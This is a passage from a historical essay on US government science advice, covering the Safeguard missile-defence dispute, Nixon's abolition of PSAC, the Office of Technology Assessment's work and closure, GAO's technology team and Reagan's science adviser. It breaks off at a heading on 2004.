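*The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) uses Nixon's papers to reconstruct what the White House knew. Three days before the announcement, DuBridge passed PSAC's doubts on to Nixon and told him that the system "can't really do the job". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had already warned Nixon that they could claim very little for it. It might work against surprise attacks on bombers, accidental launches, early Chinese attacks and very limited attacks on the silos. Nixon therefore had the technical advice, but he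 and Kissinger thought these limited aims justified the system, and they did not want to give up a weapon while the Soviet Union was building its own.

The administration still wanted scientists' public support. Outside experts began testifying against missile defence on 6 March, and the opponents eventually included all four living former presidential science advisers. In April, Kissinger sent a colleague a memo headed "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM" (anti-ballistic missile), which named more scientists who "probably favor the ABM".

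David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told senators that he had discussed the plan with people outside the Pentagon, and named Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later, Panofsky told the same senators that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the deployment unwise. Packard later conceded in writing that the Pentagon had not consulted PSAC until three days after Nixon's announcement.

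The White House also applied its confidentiality rule unevenly. It asked PSAC's members, almost all of whom opposed Safeguard, to keep their views private, but the Pentagon put forward one member, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, as a witness for the system. Even he endorsed only a very limited deployment and wanted research on a system better suited to protecting silos. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on a key vote, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved the programme.

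### The O'Neill committee

The following year the administration asked for money for more sites. Senator William Fulbright told Foster that every former presidential science adviser opposed expanding Safeguard at that time. Foster replied that he had set up a committee to review the programme and had deliberately included opponents. He said he had told its members to put politics aside and consider only whether the equipment would do what the Pentagon wanted. According to Foster, they reported that it would.

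Lawrence O'Neill, the president of a research institute that worked on missile defence for the government, had chaired the committee. Its members included Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, who had each chaired PSAC's missile panel. When senators asked for the report, the Pentagon said it was confidential. Both physicists then wrote to the senators to dispute Foster's account. Drell said Foster's remarks implied that "we made recommendations that in fact we did not make". Goldberger later testified that the deployment was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from any angle.

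The Pentagon released the report on 24 July 1970. The committee had concluded that engineers could devise a more cost-effective defence for the silos than the next phase of Safeguard, and it had reached no consensus on defending the population against China. Foster had presented the report as support for the programme while senators could not read it, and two committee members thought he had misrepresented them. He might have argued that Safeguard's equipment could do the job without being the best choice.

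Spinardi's documents show that the advisers' technical doubts were widely shared inside the programme. In December 1969 Drell reported to DuBridge on a PSAC panel study that drew almost entirely on Army briefings. The Army's missile defence agency apparently doubted that Safeguard would do much to protect the silos. One weakness was that each site relied on a single large radar, and an attacker who destroyed it would leave the nearby missiles undefended. In one analysis, the Army estimated that the first phase would save only 20 American missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that the system would meet its specifications but make only a "very slight" military contribution.

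The government finished one site, in North Dakota, and declared it fully operational in September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it. That vote does not prove the critics right, because a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union had by then restricted both sides' defences. The warning from Bell Laboratories is better evidence for their case, because it came from the programme's main contractor. The Army's doubts count for less, because its missile defence agency was promoting a newer system for protecting silos. Spinardi quotes a memo to Kissinger that described the Army as "vigorously poormouthing" Safeguard at the same time.

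### The adviser's dilemma

These disputes left advisers to choose whether to speak out when officials misrepresented technical findings. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, examines that choice. Advisers who stay silent help officials mislead the public, but if they speak out they may lose the access that made their advice useful, and the president may replace them with someone more compliant.

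Primack and von Hippel reject three common arguments for staying silent. The first is that an adviser owes an official the same confidentiality that a lawyer owes a client. They reply that a science adviser should be loyal to the country, whereas a lawyer serves one side in a dispute. The comparison would make Congress and the public the government's opponents, and the executive branch would have nearly all the lawyers.

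Others argue that the president is elected by the whole nation and bears final responsibility, so an adviser need only keep the president informed. Primack and von Hippel call this a theory of "Four-Year Elected-Dictatorship". They argue that citizens have a part in decisions between elections, and that an adviser who knows more than most has a greater duty to inform them. Their reply is persuasive in these two cases because Congress had to vote on funding for both projects, so officials who withheld or distorted the evidence were misleading the people who had to decide.

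The last argument is that a lone scientist cannot beat a government department. Primack and von Hippel answer with cases such as Shurcliff's, though they admit that an insider who makes one public statement and then returns to normal work will usually only annoy officials. Their examples are famous controversies, which makes success look more common than it probably is. The scientists who opposed Safeguard lost, even though they were more eminent and more numerous than those who fought the airliner.

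None of these replies answers Wilkey's argument that people give franker advice in private. In making it, he did not treat the adviser as the president's lawyer, and he pointed out that judges and congressional committees also deliberate in private. PSAC also had to accept secrecy to see classified evidence.

The harder question is how much future influence an adviser gives up by speaking. Primack and von Hippel think advisers overestimate what they could achieve later, often by a factor of ten, and so keep saving their influence until nobody wants their advice. The evidence from PSAC is mixed. Garwin and Drell both testified against the administration in 1970, but they evidently kept some influence on other subjects. In August 1971 they gave Kissinger a secret briefing in favour of a spy satellite that would send its pictures down by radio instead of dropping film. Kissinger approved it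 the next month and cancelled the rival design.

But less than eighteen months later the whole committee was gone, including the members who had said nothing in public. Primack and von Hippel treat the risk as one that each adviser weighs alone, although much of the harm may fall on colleagues and their work on other subjects. They could fairly reply that a committee which survives by staying silent is of little use on the most contested decisions, but the satellite case shows how much useful work a committee can do on less contested ones.

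Primack and von Hippel propose two rules. An adviser should alert the public to government policies that may threaten its health and welfare, and should speak out when officials hamper public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. The second rule is easier to defend. An official who cites a secret report to win an argument has already brought it into public debate, and Drell and Goldberger came forward only to correct what Foster had said about their report. The first rule is so broad that a president could not tell which advice would stay private. Garwin's approach to the airliner was a workable compromise, since he testified fully about the aircraft but did not disclose the advice he had given.

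Scientists did not agree on a rule at the time. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America told its members to report a study's results only to the organisation that had paid for it, unless that organisation authorised a wider audience. It published this guidance in a journal issue devoted mainly to attacking scientists who had testified against Safeguard. Scientists were still divided years later, when a panel of present and former White House advisers met in Boston and could not agree on any of the major issues before it, according to The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?*.

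### "We've been fired"

Nixon won re-election in November 1972. That autumn PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president, and its members learned at the meeting that he was disbanding the committee. Stever, who then ran the National Science Foundation, arrived late to find them leaving, and the physicist Luis Alvarez told him they had been fired.

David resigned as science adviser on 3 January 1973. Nine days later George Shultz, the treasury secretary and a presidential assistant, told Stever that the White House would abolish the Office of Science and Technology and give many of its functions to the foundation. Over lunch the next day, Stever told Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, that the government still needed something like PSAC, but they answered that this was "not in the cards".

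Nixon announced the change on 26 January in his Reorganization Plan No. 1. The plan sent the office's military work to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. It also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness.

Kennedy had created the Office of Science and Technology in 1962 through a reorganisation plan, which by law took effect unless Congress objected. Nixon now used the same procedure to abolish the office. Congress had 60 days to object and did nothing, which nearly shocked Stever. One congressman told him, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants." PSAC had even less protection because it had no basis in statute. It had also seldom advised Congress, so few legislators had a reason to keep it.

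The foundation's governing board mostly liked its new role, but many scientists outside government disliked that the adviser had to go through Shultz to reach the president. In July the White House made Stever science adviser, in addition to his existing job, and promised him direct access to Nixon. Most of the old office's staff declined to join him. PSAC formally ceased to exist on 1 July 1973, according to the Nixon Library's *FG 209 President's Science Advisory Committee*, a guide to the White House files on the committee.

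### Revenge or a long decline

The usual explanation is that Nixon abolished PSAC to punish the scientists for opposing him. Spinardi in passing describes the abolition as a sign of Nixon's displeasure. Garwin says only that his report on the airliner "may have contributed". Stever calls it simplistic to blame the missile dispute, because animosity had been building for years. He points to the growth of rival White House offices, PSAC's spread into less clear-cut subjects and the loss of trust during the Vietnam War.

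Henry Simmons wrote the memo *Presidential Science Advice* in March 1975 for James Cannon, an aide to President Ford. It quotes an insider who compared the scientists' arrival in the White House to a heart transplant that met a real need, "but in the end it was finally rejected". Simmons writes that later PSAC members were comparative strangers who lacked the wartime ties of the first ones. Donald Hornig sent Lyndon Johnson memos so long that the president's staff had to summarise them. Hornig also lost credibility because his attempts to protect basic research from wartime budget cuts looked like lobbying for scientists.

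Under Nixon, DuBridge made enemies by bypassing the budget office and other White House staff. In 1971 the White House asked for inventions that would bring voters quick and visible benefits, and put the former head of the airliner project in charge of the search. The science office mostly proposed spending more on existing work, and the effort disappointed the White House. Simmons argues that by then Nixon's staff saw the scientists themselves as a problem.

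Simmons still thinks the public disputes mattered. He judges that the airliner dispute did the most damage to the advisory system, and lists scientists' willingness to speak out against presidential programmes among the main causes of its end. Stever's memoir quotes a passage that appears word for word in Simmons's memo, so Stever probably knew the memo and the two accounts should not count as fully independent.

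Eugene Skolnikoff, who had served on the science adviser's staff, and Harvey Brooks, a former PSAC member, also blamed the advisers' own work. In *Science Advice in the White House?* (1975), they argued that the Office of Science and Technology promoted programmes in oceanography and other fields while claiming to judge them impartially. PSAC and the office had foreseen almost every crisis of the 1970s, but their reports seldom explained what the problems would mean for the economy, foreign policy or the president. These failings explain why the advisers had lost influence, but not why Nixon dismissed them.

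The timing fits both explanations. PSAC lasted more than three years after the first missile defence hearings, which seems slow for revenge, although Nixon may have preferred to wait until after the election. The plan's other targets also suggest a wider effort to shrink the White House staff. But a wish to streamline the staff would not explain why Shultz and Ash refused any replacement for PSAC, even Stever's modest, unfunded proposal. Nor would it explain why, as Stever recalls, PSAC's name was "anathema" to the White House.

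Other White House records show how personal the missile dispute had become. In 1969 Patrick Buchanan, one of Nixon's advisers, proposed a release of secret intelligence timed to embarrass Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent of Safeguard. He asked whether Kennedy would then get Jerome Wiesner to deny the facts. Buchanan, at least, now saw Wiesner, who had been John Kennedy's science adviser, as a political opponent's expert. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, warned against such tactics.

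In a comment on *In Sputnik's Shadow*, Wang's history of the committee, Panofsky described the advisers' difficult function as "moderating scientific and technological excesses". Eisenhower had wanted this from them because he doubted much of what the armed services told him. Nixon wanted the airliner and the missile defence, so he saw the same scepticism as opposition. The committee's long decline probably made it easy to abolish, and the public dissent best explains why the White House did not want another.

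## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

By the time Nixon dismissed PSAC, legislators had created an advisory office of their own.

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said that congressional committees wanting expert advice on a research programme often had to ask the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. That October a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, began hearings on where Congress could get better advice. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, told its members that the executive branch's scientific work had outgrown their ability to deal with it.

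Daddario was also worried about pollution. In 1966 his subcommittee raised the idea of technology assessment, a study of a technology's likely good and bad effects to help Congress decide how to respond. Industry critics called this "technology arrestment". Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to predict a technology's effects, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario answered that the new office would inform Congress and would not regulate. In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, a history of the office, Kunkle (1995) argues that the wish for advice independent of the president did more to create the office than concern about technology did.

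In the House debate of February 1972, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The bill as drafted let the president appoint four members of the office's governing board. Jack Brooks of Texas calculated that the president would influence seven of the board's eleven votes, and the House agreed to fill the board with legislators instead. It then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with 76 Republicans in favor and 79 against. Nixon signed it on 13 October 1972.

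### How the office worked

The final law gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The leaders of the two chambers appointed them, and the chair alternated between the House and Senate. The board hired the director for a term of up to six years and could remove the director early. An advisory council of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. Congress funded OTA through its own annual budget, starting with $2 million for fiscal year 1974.

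OTA had better legal access to information than most advisory bodies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, federal agencies had to supply information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. The law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it depended on evidence that others had produced. It could publish its findings unless national security law forbade it or the board chose to withhold them under Freedom of Information Act exemptions.

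Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a full assessment. A chair could do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The reports set out policy options without recommending one. In January 1974 Mosher, the board's first vice-chairman, warned the advisory council that Congress "would immediately rebel" if the office seemed to be making policy.

The outside experts soon found that they had little say. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute before his health subcommittee. The board approved the study without waiting for the council, which was not due to meet for another month. Harold Brown, the president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned as the council's chairman in 1975.

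Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, left the board in 1977, saying that Kennedy dominated the office. Daddario, the office's first director, resigned the same year. His successor, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware, drew up his own list of priorities for study and lasted little more than a year. John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took over in 1979. He asked committees each year what they needed and stayed for 14 years.

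### One assessment from request to publication

Michael Warner, a consultant, described OTA's procedure in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a critical study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He counted 15 stages between the first talks with committee staff and the closing of the file. OTA's 1985 assessment of missile defence shows how the main stages fitted together.

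Congressional committees asked for the study, but OTA's staff often suggested the topics that committees requested. Staff also settled most disagreements with board members' aides before the board met, so its meetings averaged less than an hour. The board ordered the missile defence assessment on 22 March 1984.

A typical project team had a director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. It contracted out large parts of the research to universities and companies, and an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people met about three times to criticise the work. Guyford Stever, the science adviser who had seen PSAC shut down, chaired the missile defence panel. The panel's members included an executive of Bell Laboratories and a director at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). After talking to the committees' staffs, OTA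 also decided to cover anti-satellite weapons in a companion report.

As many as 100 outsiders might review a draft, but the project team decided which criticisms to accept. The director then sent the board the final text with a memo listing the reviewers' main objections and OTA's replies. The board normally took about two weeks to approve it for release. A report was 200 or 300 pages long, took one to two years and cost about $500,000. OTA completed 15 to 20 a year.

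### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1970s critics, including Brown, faulted OTA for avoiding defence. OTA first addressed defence policy in 1981, with a report on where to base the MX missile. Two years later President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete, partly with lasers and particle beams in space.

OTA expected Congress to ask about the plan and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT and former OTA employee, to study the beam weapons. Carter held high security clearances and spent three days at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an X-ray laser. His contract cost $29,700, $300 less than Gibbons could spend without the board's approval. A Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the results in time for a hearing.

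OTA published *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) as a background paper, a type of report that did not need the board's approval. Carter concluded that the prospect of a successful defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it. Gibbons read long passages aloud at the hearing the next day, and newspapers and politicians treated the paper as OTA's official verdict.

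The Pentagon asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The SDI office's own study team, Los Alamos National Laboratory and three prominent physicists wrote critiques. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's objections to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, an inventor of the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief. All three advised him not to withdraw it. Warner objected that none of them favoured strategic defence, and Townes had indeed opposed the programme in public. But Warner listed the paper's critics without explaining any technical error they had found.

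His complaints about procedure were stronger. Carter had links with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI. An Army official had warned him and his OTA supervisor that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but they published it without a formal security clearance. Several senators accused OTA of leaking secrets. Kunkle writes that the charges did not hold up. OTA's advisory council also told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study.

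The board ordered the full missile defence assessment a month before Carter's paper appeared. That day, Senator Ted Stevens, the board's Republican vice-chairman, warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

The 1985 assessment set the new weapons in their policy context but left room for more technical detail. OTA supplied it in *SDI* (1988), which took almost two years and covered the system's technology, its software and its ability to survive attack. OTA concluded that the defence would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. One reason was that the software would have to direct the destruction of thousands of warheads, and nobody could test it under real conditions beforehand.

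The public edition is incomplete. Three chapters, on how an attacker might evade or destroy the defence, take up about 6 kilobytes each online, while most of the others take up between 150 and 900. The most likely reason is that these chapters relied on classified material. If so, OTA had the same problem as PSAC, because the executive branch decided how much of OTA's evidence the public could see.

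The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the software finding under "incorrect assertions". Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted". OTA's full assessment, which had an advisory panel and outside review, thus drew much the same attack as Carter's hurried paper.

Carter's judgement has held up well. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group estimated that an informed decision about beam weapons would require ten or more years of intensive research, even in the best case. The government never deployed SDI. In 1993 two former directors of the programme defended the $30 billion spent on it by pointing to the technology it had produced, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) credits that work with preparing the way for today's missile defences. Those defences are much more limited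 than the one Carter assessed, so they do not refute him. The software finding is harder to judge, because nobody built the system and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

OTA's influence on the programme is also uncertain. Congress cut the administration's request for the 1987 financial year from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. In an article that year, *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, Scribner linked the cuts to the programme's declining technical credibility, which he attributed to expert studies in general. He also mentioned congressional anger over the administration's new reading of the 1972 missile defence treaty.

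### Bimber and Guston on neutrality

Outside the SDI dispute, OTA earned a reputation for balance. In 1991 a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution found that OTA was "considered highly credible by members of both parties". This is surprising because one might expect experts who work for politicians to drift towards their employers' views.

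In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bimber attributes OTA's neutrality to its incentives. An adviser who serves one president gains by helping that president win arguments. OTA had to satisfy a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, as well as committees in both chambers with competing interests. A report that helped one party would have given the other a reason to cut OTA's budget. The safest strategy was to write reports that both sides could use, which meant setting out options and leaving the choice to Congress. On this account, OTA could stay neutral even if its staff had political opinions, because acting on them would have put its budget at risk.

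David Guston, a political scientist then at Rutgers University, used OTA as an example of a boundary organisation. He defines this in the *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) as an organisation that works between science and politics and answers to both. People from each side take part, with professional staff to mediate between them, and together they produce things that each side can use for its own purposes. A patent, for example, lets a scientist prove who made a discovery first and lets a politician measure what public research money has produced.

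Guston argues that a boundary organisation, which works between science and politics, can be stable because it is accountable to both sides. OTA negotiated the parties' disagreements inside the office during each study and produced reports that either party could use. This contrasts with the common assumption that advisers stay honest by keeping away from politicians.

OTA fits the political part of this definition better than the scientific part. Politicians could dismiss the director and cut the budget, while scientists could only advise, and the board had sidelined their council almost immediately. Scientists' real power over OTA came from serving as panelists and reviewers, who could damage its reputation by objecting in public.

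The SDI dispute also shows a limit of Bimber's explanation. Carter's paper bypassed the board, where the two parties had equal votes, so the trouble it caused is unsurprising. But the 1988 assessment went through the full procedure and still angered supporters of the programme. A clear answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a weapon will work, helps one side however careful the analysis.

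### How the funding ended

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in OTA's existence. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to begin with Congress. Within weeks the Senate Republican Policy Committee proposed closing OTA and leaving much of its work to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that answers legislators' questions.

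OTA's budget for the 1995 financial year was $21.3 million, its highest in cash terms, though its real value had fallen since 1992. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article sympathetic to reviving the office, reports that OTA never cost as much as 1 per cent of Congress's budget. The law capped permanent staff at 143, but published staff figures reached 210 in 1993, probably because OTA had begun to count contractors. In the 1995 debate, Representative Henry Hyde put the total at 190.

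Hyde, an Illinois Republican, supported a plan by his fellow Republican Amo Houghton to save the office. It would have cut 50 jobs, reduced the budget to $15 million and moved the remaining analysts to CRS. The House adopted such a transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected it, arguing that the merger would harm CRS. The final budget law did not include a transfer and provided $3.6 million to close the office.

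Congress closed the office by ending its funding, so it did not need to repeal the 1972 act. The act is still law, but the office has no board, staff or money.

### The arguments for closing it

OTA's critics and supporters complained most often that it was slow. A House term lasts two years, so a study that took 18 months could easily miss the vote that had prompted it. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee after the 1994 election, later said that too often the process produced "reports that came well after the decisions had been made". He wanted shorter studies tied to the budget timetable.

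Ron Packard, who managed the budget bill in the House, accepted that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. CRS had a science division, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had technical staff. Congress could also commission studies from the National Academy of Sciences or universities. Closing OTA would save its management and administrative costs without necessarily losing its function.

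Kunkle's history unintentionally strengthens this argument. In 1970 the head of what became CRS warned that technology assessments would be controversial and that his staff had no experience defending such work in public. This gave Congress a good reason to create a separate office, but the reason became weaker once OTA learned to avoid controversy.

The charge of bias rested on more than SDI. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's life and the Senate for most of it, so most of the chairs who could request a study were Democrats. Warner examined a January 1984 OTA workshop on arms control in space. Its chairman, McGeorge Bundy, had been Kennedy's national security adviser and had called Reagan's SDI speech irresponsible. By Warner's count, at least nine of the other participants had publicly criticised SDI and only one clearly sympathised with strategic defence.

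Many Republicans came to see OTA as a source of scientific justification for liberal policies. Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation in technology policy, also criticised OTA's claim to objectivity. He argued that deciding what to study and how to frame it always involves value judgements, and that OTA's neutral presentation tended to hide them.

OTA also served a narrow clientele. The policy brief *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) cites a finding that committees chaired by members of OTA's board received about a quarter of its studies. (This Warner is Justin Warner, not the Heritage critic.) An ordinary member of Congress could get a briefing or a background paper but could not commission a full assessment.

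### The replies

OTA's defenders pointed out that its staff also testified, briefed members and circulated interim papers during long studies. Rush Holt, a physicist who entered Congress after the office had closed, said in 2006 that many of its reports were still useful. These points answer only part of the complaint. A slow report can still inform later decisions on subjects that stay before Congress for years, such as the health effects of a chemical or the future of a weapon, but it can't help with a bill that has already passed.

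The duplication argument is weaker. Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked for a House committee, explained that the National Academies usually try to agree on a recommendation, while many legislators want a trustworthy account of their options. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, told the Senate in 1995 that 58 per cent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 per cent at GAO. He added that GAO relied on OTA for the technical parts of its studies.

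After OTA closed in 1995, GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. By April 2020 it had completed 16, about as many as OTA used to complete in a year. Congress briefly used the National Academies more, then returned to its earlier level of use. Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* summarises a study of committee hearings, which found that committees that had relied on OTA could not attract the same level of experts from research organisations after it closed.

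OTA's choice of authors and panels for its SDI studies gives some support to the charge of bias, but there is much less support for applying that charge to the whole office. Even Warner judged OTA's quality controls to be as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, and he proposed tighter rules instead of closure. Three Republicans, Grassley, Houghton and Hyde, wanted to save the office or its work in 1995. The critics also did not refute most of the SDI studies' technical conclusions.

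### Why so few people fought for it

Granger Morgan, an engineer and former OTA staff member, wrote a week after the decision that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to cut Congress's budget. Guston agrees that the Republicans closed OTA mainly to demonstrate fiscal discipline. Other writers attribute the closure to hostility toward the office. Duffany quotes journalists who say that Newt Gingrich, the new speaker of the House, "particularly despised" it, and Morgan now says that its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative was part of the reason. Both explanations are plausible, but other agencies with more enemies survived the same budget.

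Bimber noted that OTA's role in lawmaking was less formal than that of the other congressional agencies. Members need the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates when they vote on bills, but no bill had to wait for an OTA report. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), a Cato Unbound essay on OTA's history, argues that OTA's neutrality in the 1980s left it an easy target for cuts.

Kunkle explains that OTA became less visible because it avoided the most heated questions to keep its reputation for fairness. If it had taken a bolder role, conservatives would have accused it of meddling in policy. If it had presented itself only as a source of information, they could have asked why the Congressional Research Service shouldn't do the work instead. Reports that set out everyone's options fairly also gave no side a victory to thank OTA for.

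The 1994 election probably made this worse. OTA worked most closely with committee chairs, and the Democratic chairs lost their positions when Republicans took control of Congress. Their successors in the House had never been able to request a study as chairs. The strategy Bimber describes had kept OTA from making too many enemies in either party, but OTA also needed members who would lose something if it closed.

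### The Government Accountability Office's team

Congress began to rebuild some of this capacity in 2001, when it set aside up to $500,000 for a trial at GAO (renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004). For the trial, GAO studied the use of fingerprints and other biometric data at the border. Later assessments depended on small sums and changing instructions in budget reports. In January 2019 GAO announced a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140.

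The team has been more productive than GAO was before. In September 2025 GAO said it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019, about six a year. It also issues two-page explainers, including one on AI agents that month, and advises members of Congress and staff on AI when they ask. Since November 2024 it has published reports on technologies that might affect Americans within ten years. A two-page note cannot examine a subject in as much depth as OTA did, but for AI systems that change within months it may be more useful than a report that takes two years.

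GAO also has far more political protection than OTA had, because it audits the whole government and legislators in both parties need it for that work. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes how OTA's rise and fall shaped the new team, and suggests that Congress would let the team grow if it earned legislators' trust. GAO's auditing habits are a drawback, though, because most of its work looks back at how agencies have spent money. One Senate aide told Tudor and Warner that GAO would need six to eight months just to staff a study of facial recognition. The team also has no board of legislators from both parties to approve its studies.

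The team's place inside a larger agency put it at risk in 2025, when House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 per cent. Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, warned that the cuts would force the agency to end all technical assistance to Congress and curtail its investment in science and technology. The team was still operating in July 2026, but Congress had never established it in statute, so GAO could shrink or merge it without a change in the law.

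### Efforts to revive OTA

Supporters have tried repeatedly to restore OTA's funding. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the Senate removed it. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that year to rename and modernise the office. The bill attracted 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. When he tried again in the next two Congresses, the number of co-sponsors fell to 31 and then 11, all Democrats. The main Republican supporter in the Senate, Thom Tillis, has declined to sponsor another version.

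In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, citing AI among their reasons, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. The request was less than a third of OTA's last full budget, even before adjusting for inflation. Takano's office said later in 2025 that it still planned to reintroduce the bill.

Reformers disagree about whether the old design is worth restoring. Zachary Graves and Daniel Schuman's 2020 proposal, the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, calls for a faster office that would serve ordinary members, give its director more power and pay more attention to ethics and economics. Tudor and Warner think Congress, whose committee staff fell by 35 per cent between 1985 and 2015, already has more information than it can use. They would create a new office inside Congress to help members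 and staff with immediate tasks, such as checking the technical content of a draft bill.

Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the problem. In 2019, the academy recommended that GAO and CRS do more and that Congress appoint its own science and technology adviser. The academy did not assess reviving OTA, partly because Congress had declined to fund it for so long. Michael McCord, who served on the study's panel, doubted that a restored office would keep enough support to survive.

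The newest proposals follow that approach. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill published in July, would make GAO's technology team permanent in law. Its companion, the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser. When the commission published the GAO bill, it was still looking for sponsors in Congress.

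## The White House science office since 1976

While the Office of Technology Assessment was still working out its role, Congress restored the White House science office that Nixon had abolished. Gerald Ford wanted the White House to have a science adviser again, and in May 1976 he signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act, which created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP still exists.

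### What the act could and could not provide

A president can abolish OSTP only if Congress changes the law, whereas Nixon closed the earlier office without needing a vote in Congress. The president nominates OSTP's director, the Senate must confirm the nominee, and Congress funds the office each year.

The director advises the president on the scientific side of national security, health, the economy and the environment, and helps the budget office review every agency's research spending. The office can start its own studies, including technology assessments. It must report on its work to the president and Congress each year, but the president decides whether to publish its advice.

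In the act, Congress said it wanted the president to "have available independent, expert judgment", but a law cannot make a president ask for advice or wait for it before deciding. The act gives the director no fixed term, so the president can dismiss one at any time. The president also decides the director's standing in the White House. The Congressional Research Service notes that some presidents have also made the director an assistant to the president, the rank of the most senior White House staff. George W. Bush did not give his director that rank.

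Critics have accused several administrations since 1976 of politicising science. The charge can mean that officials ignored advice, chose advisers for their loyalty, altered findings or left advisory posts empty. Ignoring advice is not improper in itself, because elected officials must also weigh costs and values, which scientists cannot do for them. Altering findings does the most damage, because it misleads everyone who relies on them, including other officials. An empty post is the hardest to interpret, because a president may leave it empty out of neglect, to save money or to avoid objections.

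### Keyworth and the 1983 speech

In a speech on 23 March 1983, Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative by calling on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him in February that they favoured more work on missile defence, and a few National Security Council staff then prepared the announcement in secret. They told OSTP's director, George Keyworth, only in the last days before the speech.

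Keyworth was a physicist from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb and had long championed missile defence, had recommended him for the job. By most accounts the missile defence plan startled Keyworth, but he helped with the speech announcing it and became one of the programme's most active public defenders. He saw himself as a member of the president's team, not a spokesman for scientists.

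In 1982 Keyworth had set up the White House Science Council, a committee of outside experts. It reported to him, whereas PSAC had reported to the president. A few council members heard about the plan shortly before the speech, but most learned of it too late to influence it. John Bardeen, a council member who had won two Nobel prizes in physics, later complained that the council had not reviewed the plan.

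Nobody had given Reagan a technical assessment of his plan, so he did not overrule one. The main government study, led by the former NASA chief James Fletcher, began after the speech. Under Eisenhower, by contrast, PSAC had assessed Nike-Zeus before the president decided against producing it. The secrecy in 1983 extended beyond scientists, since George Shultz, the secretary of state, also learned of the plan just days before the speech.

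The evidence therefore shows that Reagan did not seek advice, and that Keyworth then lent his scientific standing to a decision already made. Teller's recommendation gives some support to the charge that Reagan had chosen a loyal adviser, but it doesn't show that he chose Keyworth to endorse missile defence. There is no sign that anyone altered OSTP's findings, and the director's post was filled. Reagan had also complied with the 1976 act, which set no deadline for consulting anyone. Critical studies from the Office of Technology Assessment came later and went to Congress.

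### The charges of 2004

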